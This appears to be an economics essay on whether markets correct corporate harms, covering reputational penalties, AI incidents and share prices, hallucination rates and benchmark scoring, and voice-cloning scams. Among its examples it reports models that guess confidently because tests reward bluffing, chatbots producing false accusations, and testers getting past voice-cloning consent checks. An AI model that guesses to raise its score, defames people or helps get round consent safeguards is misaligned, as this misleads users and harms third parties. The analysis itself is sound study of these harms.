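R is the return on the firm's shares that day and M is the return on the market. β measures how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their usual daily drift. Adding the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement gives the effect of the news, provided nothing else happened to the firm on those days.

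Suppose a regulator announces that a company worth £2 billion, with a β of 1.2 and almost no drift, misled its customers. Over three days the market rises by 0.5 per cent, so the shares should rise by 0.6 per cent, but they fall by 2.4 per cent. The abnormal return is −3 per cent, or a loss of £60 million. If the regulator has ordered the company to pay a £5 million fine and £10 million in compensation, the remaining £45 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

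This subtraction works only if investors learn everything at once and the direct costs are known. In the United States, they usually learn of an investigation first, then of its findings, then of the fine, and perhaps years later of a class action. Cases brought by Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) were much easier to study, because the FSA announced nothing until a case was over, then published its findings and the penalty together, and private lawsuits by investors hardly ever followed.

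For *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) collected all 341 enforcement announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange between January 2001 and January 2011. Only 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 of these because news had reached the public early, seven because the compensation was unknown, three because the company had changed owners and five because other company news came out at the same time, which left 40 cases. In 26 the victims were customers or investors, such as people who had bought unsuitable mortgage products, and in the other 14 they were third parties.

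| Averages, as shares of the firm's value | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Abnormal return left after these payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | +0.43% |

The small gain in the third-party cases is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues estimate that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines across all 40 cases. In the cases where the victims were customers or investors, the average reputational loss was about 18 times the average fine, or about seven times the average fine and compensation combined.

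A penalty of this size can make misconduct unprofitable. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2010) reason that a firm is deterred when its gain from a wrong is less than p(D + R), where p is the chance of punishment, D the legal penalty and R the reputational one. Suppose a wrong earns £3 million, regulators punish one such wrong in five, and the fine is £1 million. If the victims are strangers and R is zero, the expected cost is £200,000 and the wrong is profitable. The expected cost rises to £3.8 million, more than the gain, if the victims are customers and R is £18 million. But the victims receive none of that £18 million, and losing it leaves the firm with less to compensate them.

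### How strong is the evidence on customers and strangers?

The British study is careful, but its third-party cases are a poor stand-in for serious harm to strangers. Half of them were failures to report transactions properly. The FSA fined HSBC and UBS £100,000 each for this in 2005, and it is hard to name anyone who was hurt. Investors may have reacted little because the offence seemed unimportant, not because its victims were outsiders. Four more cases involved weak controls against money laundering, which can do real damage, though to people nobody could identify.

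The sample also has only 14 third-party cases, so the data are still compatible with a true average fall of about 2 per cent. When Armour and colleagues control for the firm's size and sector, the payment ordered and the financial crisis, the difference between the two groups shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5, though it remains statistically significant. When they restore most of the discarded cases, for a total of 80, the average fall is 1.32 per cent in the customer and investor cases and still near zero in the third-party cases. The direction of the result therefore seems more certain than its size. They also checked whether the falls merely reflected profits lost from stopping the misconduct, and found no sign that they did.

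Pollution makes a better test, because its victims are often strangers and the harm can be severe. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost significant market value when news of a violation broke. These losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which left an average reputational penalty indistinguishable from zero. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value, whereas in the British cases the size of the payment did not predict the reputational loss. A summary of the American study by the asset manager Mirova gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the 2005 result and repeated the analysis on newer data. The falls in value were smaller,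 and the average reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero.

So polluters paid because the law made them. In the model's terms, regulators and courts had raised s for pollution above zero.

Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do. *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime* (Alexander, 1999) examined reports about public corporations accused of federal crimes. Reports that customers ended or suspended their business, and that managers or employees left, were more common when the victims were customers, as in fraud, than when they were third parties, as in environmental crime. Such reports depend on what journalists and companies choose to mention, but they are closer to test 3 than share prices are.

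Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, explain why the pattern should arise. Bad news damages a firm's reputation with the people it deals with if they conclude that they are at greater risk and can reduce that risk by going elsewhere. Fraud against customers meets both conditions. Someone who lives beside a polluting factory is in danger whether or not he buys its products, so he can't protect himself by shopping elsewhere. Price-fixing harms customers but may still bring little reputational penalty, because when every supplier has joined the scheme, customers have nowhere better to go.

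Their account also allows for exceptions. A firm that harms strangers can lose customers who take the harm as a warning about how it might treat them. Customers of a company that falsifies its pollution records may wonder what else it has falsified. Some will leave out of disgust, though Alexander and Arlen think most do not. An AI company that leaks strangers' photographs could frighten customers who have stored their own photographs with it.

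### What happens to share prices after AI failures?

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. The falls were larger for small firms than for big ones, and larger for recent failures than for older ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

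This order is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. An inaccurate product disappoints its buyer, while the victim of an unfair one is often a job applicant or borrower who never chose it. But the four categories describe what went wrong, and the hypothesis is about who was hurt. A driver-assistance system that fails to brake may injure the driver or a pedestrian. A privacy failure may expose the company's own subscribers or people whose pictures it collected without asking. The categories can also overlap. If a face-recognition system matches the wrong man and police arrest him, the system was inaccurate and endangered him, and it was also unfair if it makes more errors with people of his race. A researcher who classifies the case as an accuracy failure counts the fall in the company's share price under accuracy.

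The 120 events fall into four categories, an average of 30 each, so a few dramatic cases could change the ranking. The fall in a company's value also includes any fines and damages investors expect, which may differ between a privacy breach and a wrong answer. The ranking therefore doesn't show that fairness failures go uncorrected, but it is a reason to run a better test, in which researchers sort the same incidents by victim and subtract the expected legal costs.

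*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports that AI incidents at American banks and financial firms brought an average abnormal return of −21.04 per cent, about eight times the fall in the British customer and investor cases. But the study covers only five firms. If one of them had lost 90 per cent of its value for any reason, losses of just 3.8 per cent at each of the other four would produce the same average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them, which could be a result of the incidents or a sign that the firms were already in trouble. The reported effect on the rest of the industry, −0.13 per cent over three days, is small enough to be lost in ordinary market movements. This evidence is weak, and the 21 per cent figure is not a sound basis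 for estimating what an AI failure costs.

Event studies can also miss losses at AI companies. At a company worth $3 trillion, a loss of $1 billion is 0.03 per cent of its value, far less than its shares move on a quiet day. Private companies have no public share price to study. In the incident records that Allmendinger and colleagues collected up to September 2026, OpenAI, which they class as private, appears more often than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) except Alphabet, Google's parent.

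News about one AI company can also move its rivals' shares and the whole market, as the litigation consultancy Brattle warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). If a chatbot maker's shares fall by 6 per cent and the same news lowers the comparison index by 2 per cent, a study with a β of 1 will attribute a fall of only 4 per cent to the news. If the index instead rises by 1 per cent because rivals gain customers, the study will attribute a fall of 7 per cent to the news.

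Investors may have taken the risk into account long before an incident. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared companies with good and bad ratings on environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, shares in the badly rated companies did 4 percentage points worse, after adjusting for how much AI might affect the companies' productivity. Social ratings explained most of the gap, particularly those for data privacy and security. An event study of a later incident measures only the loss that investors had not already priced in. If they already see a 60 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost a company $100 million, its market value will fall by only $40 million when the scandal happens.

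### What companies warn investors about

Company filings are another kind of evidence. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If a harm comes back to the company as a cost, its filings should warn about that kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 AI incidents where the company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether it had named the relevant type of risk in either.

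The filings named the type of risk in 67 per cent of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security holes, but in 2 per cent of cases involving harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned about that sort of output in its filings. The same month, changes to Alphabet's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and no filing had mentioned a risk of that type.

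Companies that issue many warnings will match more incidents by chance. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. By chance alone, 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social harms would have had an earlier warning. The real figures were 62 and 1 per cent. Broad lists of warnings can therefore explain most of the coverage of system failures, but not why almost no social harms had an earlier warning.

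Fraud and scams don't fit the hypothesis as well. Their victims are often strangers to the company, yet filings named the type of risk in 58 per cent of fraud incidents, a higher rate than for privacy or discrimination. Allmendinger and colleagues stress the other 42 per cent and suggest that platforms rarely bear the losses from scams, partly because American law shields them from liability for what others post. But scams may also cost platforms more than a simple division between customers and strangers would predict. The filings are not enough to choose between these explanations, because a missing warning may mean that the harm cost the company nothing or that the company did not disclose a real cost. Company size also makes the filings harder to interpret. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, perhaps because no single AI failure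 matters much to investors in such large companies.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Some harms are technically easier to fix than others. Hallucination rates may be falling because customers complained, or because of general improvements that developers would have made anyway. The best comparison is between harms that the same tool could reduce but that fall on different people. Suppose a voice-cloning company can detect when somebody copies a voice without permission. If it runs the detector for its subscribers' voices but not for other people's, technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference in protection.

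Fraud differs from errors such as false citations because fraudsters change tactics when a platform blocks them. If a platform stops half of 1,000 scam attempts, 500 get through. If it then stops three-quarters, but the fraudsters respond by making 2,000 attempts, 500 still get through. The platform may have spent a lot in response to real pressure, with no visible effect on victims. For harms of this kind, researchers should measure attempts, the share blocked and what an attack costs the attacker, as well as the final losses.

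Changes in reporting can create a false trend or hide a real one. The OECD, which monitors news of AI incidents, notes that they have attracted more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures harm per use. Delays in reporting can also make the most recent months look safer than they were. Atherton (2025) observes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of the cases the AI Incident Database added between August and October 2025 came to light late.

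Corporate warnings have the same weakness. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in no filing fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But coverage of many risks rose together after ChatGPT's release, which may mean only that lawyers were writing longer lists. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were especially exposed, and their warnings became a poorer guide to which companies would suffer a breach. Surveys of random samples of people, and tests that put the same questions to successive versions of a product, avoid much of this problem.

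Share prices also reflect the expected cost of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. Suppose an AI company loses $500 million in market value after an incident and pays a $50 million fine. A researcher who subtracts only the fine will report a reputational penalty of $450 million and may conclude that customers are punishing the company. But if investors were expecting $300 million in damages, the reputational penalty is only $150 million. A law shielding the company from lawsuits would then remove $300 million of the pressure on it, whereas it would remove none if investors had expected no damages.

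## Is the market correcting hallucination?

Hallucination is probably the AI harm that markets have the best chance of correcting. The buyer of a false answer is usually the first to act on it, often discovers the error, and can choose among several suppliers. Investors also seem to take these errors seriously. In the event study of 120 AI incidents, accuracy failures lowered companies' value more than other failures did. The best measured hallucination rates have fallen a long way since 2025, and developers advertise the improvement. It is harder to show that customers forced this improvement, and false answers also hurt some people who are not customers.

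### How far have hallucination rates fallen?

The most useful independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of 3,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. It counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a rate of 25 per cent (10 out of 40).

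Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier version of the test was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent, no better than the model it replaced, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By spring 2026 the lowest rate was 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon now have rates of about 4 per cent.

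The lowest hallucination rate on a leaderboard can be a poor guide to the models people use. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) described Carbon as still unreleased in mid-November. In June, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, listed hallucination rates of 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the test in October 2026, so small differences between results from the two versions mean little.

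The rate can also make a good model look bad. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 57% | 86% | About 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12 |
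| Gemini 4 Carbon | At least 45% | 4.2% | 2.3 at most |

Fable's rate is high because it guesses at more than half of the few questions it doesn't answer correctly. A buyer needs to see both columns, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list.

Everyday questions are easier. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that in OpenAI's own tests on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 7.3 per cent of answers from GPT-5 Thinking contained a major error. The figure rose to 8.8 per cent with GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8 per cent with GPT-5.2.

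### Are developers competing for careful buyers?

AI developers certainly advertise as if buyers care about hallucination. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate 55 per cent below its predecessor's on a test that involves searching the web, and 35 per cent below on a test of recall. OpenAI promised 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which introduced a new default model for ChatGPT. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) put the model's low hallucination rate in the headline.

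This nearly passes the test of a voluntary fix, because no law required these companies to reach a particular error rate. But the OpenAI figure comes from internal tests and compares the product only with OpenAI's previous model, so buyers can't use it to judge whether a rival is better.

Complaints seem to reach the developers. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. On especially difficult conversations of this kind, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another substantial fall, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The market account depends on this process, in which customers notice a fault and the firm works on it. But the process can only work directly on errors that somebody caught, and errors are easy to miss. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant,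 a user asks whether some algebra is right, and it isn't. The improved model first calls it correct, then finds the mistake several lines later.

Buyers also had an alternative. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, a model that anyone may download and use, had a hallucination rate of 28 per cent and scored only four points below GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' general index. Whether many buyers switched for this reason is unknown. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a model that led on coding and overall intelligence but answered "I don't know" less often than its peers. A developer could evidently still reach the top of the rankings with such a model in the spring of 2026.

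Contracts would provide better evidence than advertising. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) note that Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI software's output. They suggest that such a promise can commit a company to preventing the problem. A promise to pay compensation for false answers might do the same for hallucination.

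### Why a model can gain by guessing

Competition can also encourage hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers compete on tests that reward bluffing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays people ask about. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but whether developers do this depends partly on how they score the answers.

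Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If a test asks for 3,650 birthdays that a model doesn't know, guessing will earn it 10 points on average and produce 3,640 false answers, while admitting it doesn't know will earn it no points.

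OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives two real models' results on the SimpleQA test. The last column below shows scores with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

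The older o4-mini scores higher on the usual measure, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers. Deducting one-twentieth of a point for each false answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

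which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one that is 80 per cent sure expects to gain 0.2. When they examined ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Buyers may therefore punish developers whose models guess less. A company that picks the model with the highest accuracy may be picking the one that guesses most when uncertain, and will suffer from its errors only after paying for it. Large customers can protect themselves by testing models on their own work. Ordinary users mostly can't, and their preferences may make the problem worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident reply to a hedged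 one, much as users like flattery.

### Have the tests changed since?

The tests have changed in part. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also blamed accuracy-based tests, and their benchmark deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Its results now count towards Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. Accuracy on the Omniscience questions is worth 10 points and avoiding hallucination 5.

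Those 5 points can make guessing lower a model's total score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest gets 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 11. If it guesses at one more question, a right answer adds 0.1 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.125, so guessing raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is at least 56 per cent. If it guesses at all 40 remaining questions and gets 8 right, its total falls to 6.8, because the other 32 are now false answers and it loses all 5 points for avoiding hallucination.

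The same index gives 10 points to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which declining to answer still earns nothing. Most of the index's other tests are also pass or fail, though many of them involve writing software or doing office tasks, where "I don't know" would seldom help anyone. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, outside the index, that gives zero to any work containing a material hallucination.

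The new scoring seems to reward developers who respond to it. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. At the index's current weights, cutting a hallucination rate from 88 to 4 per cent adds 4.2 points to a model's score. When Argon appeared in September, it was level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

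### Questions whose answers users cannot judge

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study in which journalists judged AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found significant problems in 45 per cent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, and about 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, slightly overstates the finding when it describes the 45 per cent as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented the news. The assistants' makers have since replaced the models used in the study.

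Even 20 per cent is a lot for a product people use to find out what happened. The journalists could catch the errors because they knew the stories. Most users don't, which makes the answers a credence good.

Health advice has the same difficulty. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI's score rose only from 56.5 with GPT-5.5 to 58.3 with GPT-6 Astra. On HealthBench Professional, which covers the work of clinicians, the score rose from 51.8 to 64.7. The gain may be larger there because developers respond most to customers who can recognise a bad answer. It could also be larger because the general test is close to the limit of what it can measure in the best models, as OpenAI thinks it is. Neither test measures how often patients are harmed.

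Pressure from experts may also protect the public. A doctor and a patient may use the same model, so if doctors demand fewer errors, patients benefit without having to notice the errors themselves. OpenAI's reduction in false claims about medicine, law and finance applied to ChatGPT's default model, which people can use for free. How much the public benefits depends on whether experts and the public keep using the same models and ask similar questions.

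### Invented citations in court

Invented citations waste the time of judges and opposing parties, who did not buy the AI product. But courts can make the user pay for much of this harm. This did not require a new AI law, because American federal rules already required lawyers who sign a filing to check its legal basis. Judges can fine lawyers who fail to do so or order them to pay the other side's expenses.

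Voss reports that a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A public tracker had identified 1,598 American cases involving invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

An eightfold rise makes it harder to argue that sanctions have solved the problem. Lawyers and people representing themselves may be using AI far more, and judges have learned to look for false citations, so the rise doesn't prove that the tools are getting worse. But the number of invented citations per AI-assisted filing can have fallen only if AI use and detection together grew more than eightfold. The count also excludes false citations that nobody caught.

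Sanctions for AI hallucinations fall on the lawyer, and they affect the vendor only if the lawyer leaves or demands a discount. Suppose a firm pays $110,000 in sanctions and cancels a subscription that would have earned the vendor $11,000. The vendor loses a tenth as much as the firm. It may lose more if other firms read about the case, or nothing if the lawyer blames himself for not checking the output and keeps subscribing.

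### False statements about people, and false references

A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court cited OpenAI's warnings that its product makes mistakes, and noted that the journalist had not believed the story. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely connected him with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled that August.

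Two cases are too few to show what a false accusation costs a developer. Both men learned what a chatbot had written about them and could afford to sue. A job applicant may never learn that a chatbot gave an employer false information about him, in which case he cannot sue even if the law favours him.

Fabricated references in scholarship fall between these cases and the court filings. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, but the correct year was 2001. An author who copied such a reference into a paper would waste readers' time and credit Kalai with work he never wrote.

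An academic reference is about as easy to check as a legal citation, but fewer people have a reason to check it. An opposing lawyer can help a client by showing that a citation is false. A peer reviewer is usually unpaid and gains nothing by looking up the references. Journals could impose penalties as courts do, but they would first have to find the errors.

### Who should pay when an expert relies on a false answer?

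De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the user or the developer should be liable in such cases. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe course that yields nothing and a risky one that yields a benefit but may harm a client. An AI tool gives a recommendation, which the expert can pay to check, though a check doesn't catch every hallucination. The developer can pay to make the tool more accurate, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

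One of their numerical illustrations sets the benefit at 4, the client's possible loss at 20 and the damage to the expert's reputation at 4. The risky course causes harm 30 per cent of the time. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. Suppose the tool has sound information half the time, recommends at random otherwise, and has just recommended the risky course. If a court can see the result of any check, their formulas give these expected gains for the expert:

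| Who compensates the client | Expert trusts the tool | Expert checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Developer | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Experts will check an AI tool's output if they must compensate clients for its errors, but not if they can pass that cost on to the developer. But making the experts liable leaves the developer with no reason to improve the tool, because it pays no damages and buyers won't pay more for accuracy they can't see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the tool.

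De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the expert liable works better than holding the developer liable only when the tool is good enough to use but still needs checking. As tools improve, developer liability becomes the better rule. In their illustration, a liable expert stops checking once the tool's information is sound about 89 per cent of the time. Under developer liability, an expert who is better at checking can even make the tool worse, because the developer relies on the expert to catch the tool's mistakes.

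Court sanctions resemble expert liability in the model, so the model predicts that lawyers will check their citations while vendors neglect accuracy that nobody can observe. The first prediction has plainly failed for some lawyers. The second looks too strong, since developers have reduced errors and advertised the results. The model has only one developer and one sale, so it leaves out customers who try a tool for a year and then don't renew.

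The result changes if public measurement lets buyers observe accuracy. In the model, making the expert liable is then enough, because buyers will pay for a better tool and the developer will invest in one. Tests such as AA-Omniscience supply some of this information, but a general model's score is weak evidence of the accuracy of a legal or medical product built on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about the underlying models declined in 2025.

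### Which buyers can expect correction?

The market most visibly corrects hallucination for professional buyers who can easily check an answer and who bear the consequences of a mistake. For example, code that calls a nonexistent function usually fails when a programmer runs it. Law firms are in a similar position with citations, though much of the pressure on them comes from judges. Subtle misreadings of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, and the evidence of improvement there is weaker.

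People who ask about their health, a lease or the news are probably getting better answers than they did in 2025. The improvement comes largely from competition over public tests and from customers who can recognise errors, and the people asking these questions would have trouble noticing if it stopped. There is little sign yet that the market is correcting false statements about people who never used the product, though general improvements in accuracy may make such statements rarer.

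## Who pays for voice-cloning scams, and who earns from them?

The grandfather who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice is invented, but real families have reported similar losses. In letters to four voice-cloning companies, Senator Maggie Hassan (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) described a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate a relative, and one recalled "my son's voice full of terror". But fraudsters made calls like these before voice cloning existed, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a child's, so it is often impossible to know afterwards whether a call used AI.

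### Following the $9,000

The fraudster needed a recording of the granddaughter, software to copy her voice, a phone carrier to connect the call, and a way to collect the money. The table's figure for the carrier's income is a rough guess.

| Link in the chain | Gains | Loses | A safeguard and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative who posts a video | Nothing | Peace of mind | A family safe word: free, if everyone remembers it |
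| Cloning service | $0 to $19 | Almost nothing | A spoken consent check: a minute per customer and some lost sign-ups |
| Carrier that accepts the call | A few cents | Usually nothing | Identity checks: staff time and lost business |
| Victim | Nothing | $9,000 | Calling the granddaughter back: a minute, if he thinks of it |
| Bank | Ordinary fees | Staff time, sometimes a refund | Questioning unusual withdrawals: delays for honest customers |
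| Courier or cryptocurrency kiosk | A fee | Nothing, unless caught | Limits on first payments: lost fees |

Families can do little to keep scammers from getting enough speech to clone a relative's voice. The security company McAfee estimates that three seconds are enough, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). A safe word is more practical. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) passes on that advice from a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people. For it to work, the family must agree on the word before a scammer calls.

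Even careful people can fail to check whether a caller is who they sound like. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025) gave the US Senate accounts that the nonprofit Consumer Reports had collected from its members. A Minnesota mother heard what sounded like her daughter crying, looked at a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. But a man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence believed a caller who sounded like his nephew. A New York grandparent went to the bank for $5,000 and didn't believe the teller who said it was a scam, because the voice on the phone had sounded like the grandson's.

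### How much do victims lose?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. They involved losses of $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all complaints. These victims are scattered, but the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

The $40,000 figure is a poor guide to losses from voice cloning, because investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, at about $145,000 a complaint. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. If each victim lost $9,000, that would be about 560 people. The $5 million may include calls without cloned voices, and it leaves out other crimes that can involve them, such as calls that imitate a boss to order a transfer. AI-related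 scams against businesses cost $30 million, but some of those used only written messages.

Many victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, and that victims reported only 13 per cent of scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. Among those who told nobody, 75 per cent thought a report wouldn't get their money back and 64 per cent thought it wouldn't stop future scams. Reporting is a collective-action problem, because a report mostly helps people the fraudster hasn't called yet.

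| | FBI, 2025 | Gallup, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Complaints from people and businesses | Survey of 5,173 adults |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | About $68 billion |
| Average loss | $20,699 | $5,578 |
| Share involving AI | 2% of complaints | 12% of scams |

The averages differ partly because people report large losses more often. In Gallup's data, people reported 3 per cent of scams costing under $125 to federal authorities, compared with 20 per cent of those costing $2,000 or more. The median loss was $500. Official complaints therefore make the typical scam look much more expensive than it is, while missing most of the total.

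Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, estimates that scammers personally deceived 15 million adults. If 12 per cent of those scams involved AI, there were about 1.8 million AI scams, some 80 times the FBI's count. A federal reporting rate of 13 per cent would explain only an eightfold gap. Some victims report to the FTC instead, and others may complain to the FBI without mentioning AI. Gallup's respondents were also guessing whether AI was involved, and may have blamed it for some scams that didn't use it.

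The $68 billion estimate is uncertain. About 6 per cent of respondents, or around 300 people, had personally lost money, so a few very large losses could move the total by billions. The survey's funders included JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, which all have an interest in how the public divides the blame for scams, although Gallup states that the findings are its own.

### What stops someone from cloning a stranger's voice?

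In March 2025, Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a study in which it tried to copy an employee's voice from public recordings using six free or cheap products. It looked for technical safeguards that confirmed the speaker's consent or limited customers to cloning their own voices, and did not count a checkbox claiming permission. The study concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps. NBC Miami counted five companies with easily bypassed safeguards, because the testers had also got past Resemble AI's.

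| Company | What the customer had to do | Did it stop the testers? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box or make a similar statement | No |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | No, they played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Largely; another cloning service could fake the statement |

Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. Brookman recommended that companies collect credit-card details, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent clone to a customer. He also wanted them to watermark the audio and block phrases common in scams.

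Resemble AI told NBC Miami that it had "robust safeguards". According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*, ElevenLabs listed safeguards including customer screening, signed metadata in its audio files and a "No-Go Voice" system that blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. In April 2026, ElevenLabs told Axios that it also used automated and human reviews to find violations. Lovo and Speechify, which had also received Hassan's letters, did not immediately respond to Axios.

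The "No-Go" list protects politicians and celebrities, who can sue or call a press conference, but not the granddaughter. The difference is partly technical, because a company can recognise a few hundred famous voices more easily than everybody's. But a spoken consent statement protects everyone, and Descript was already using one.

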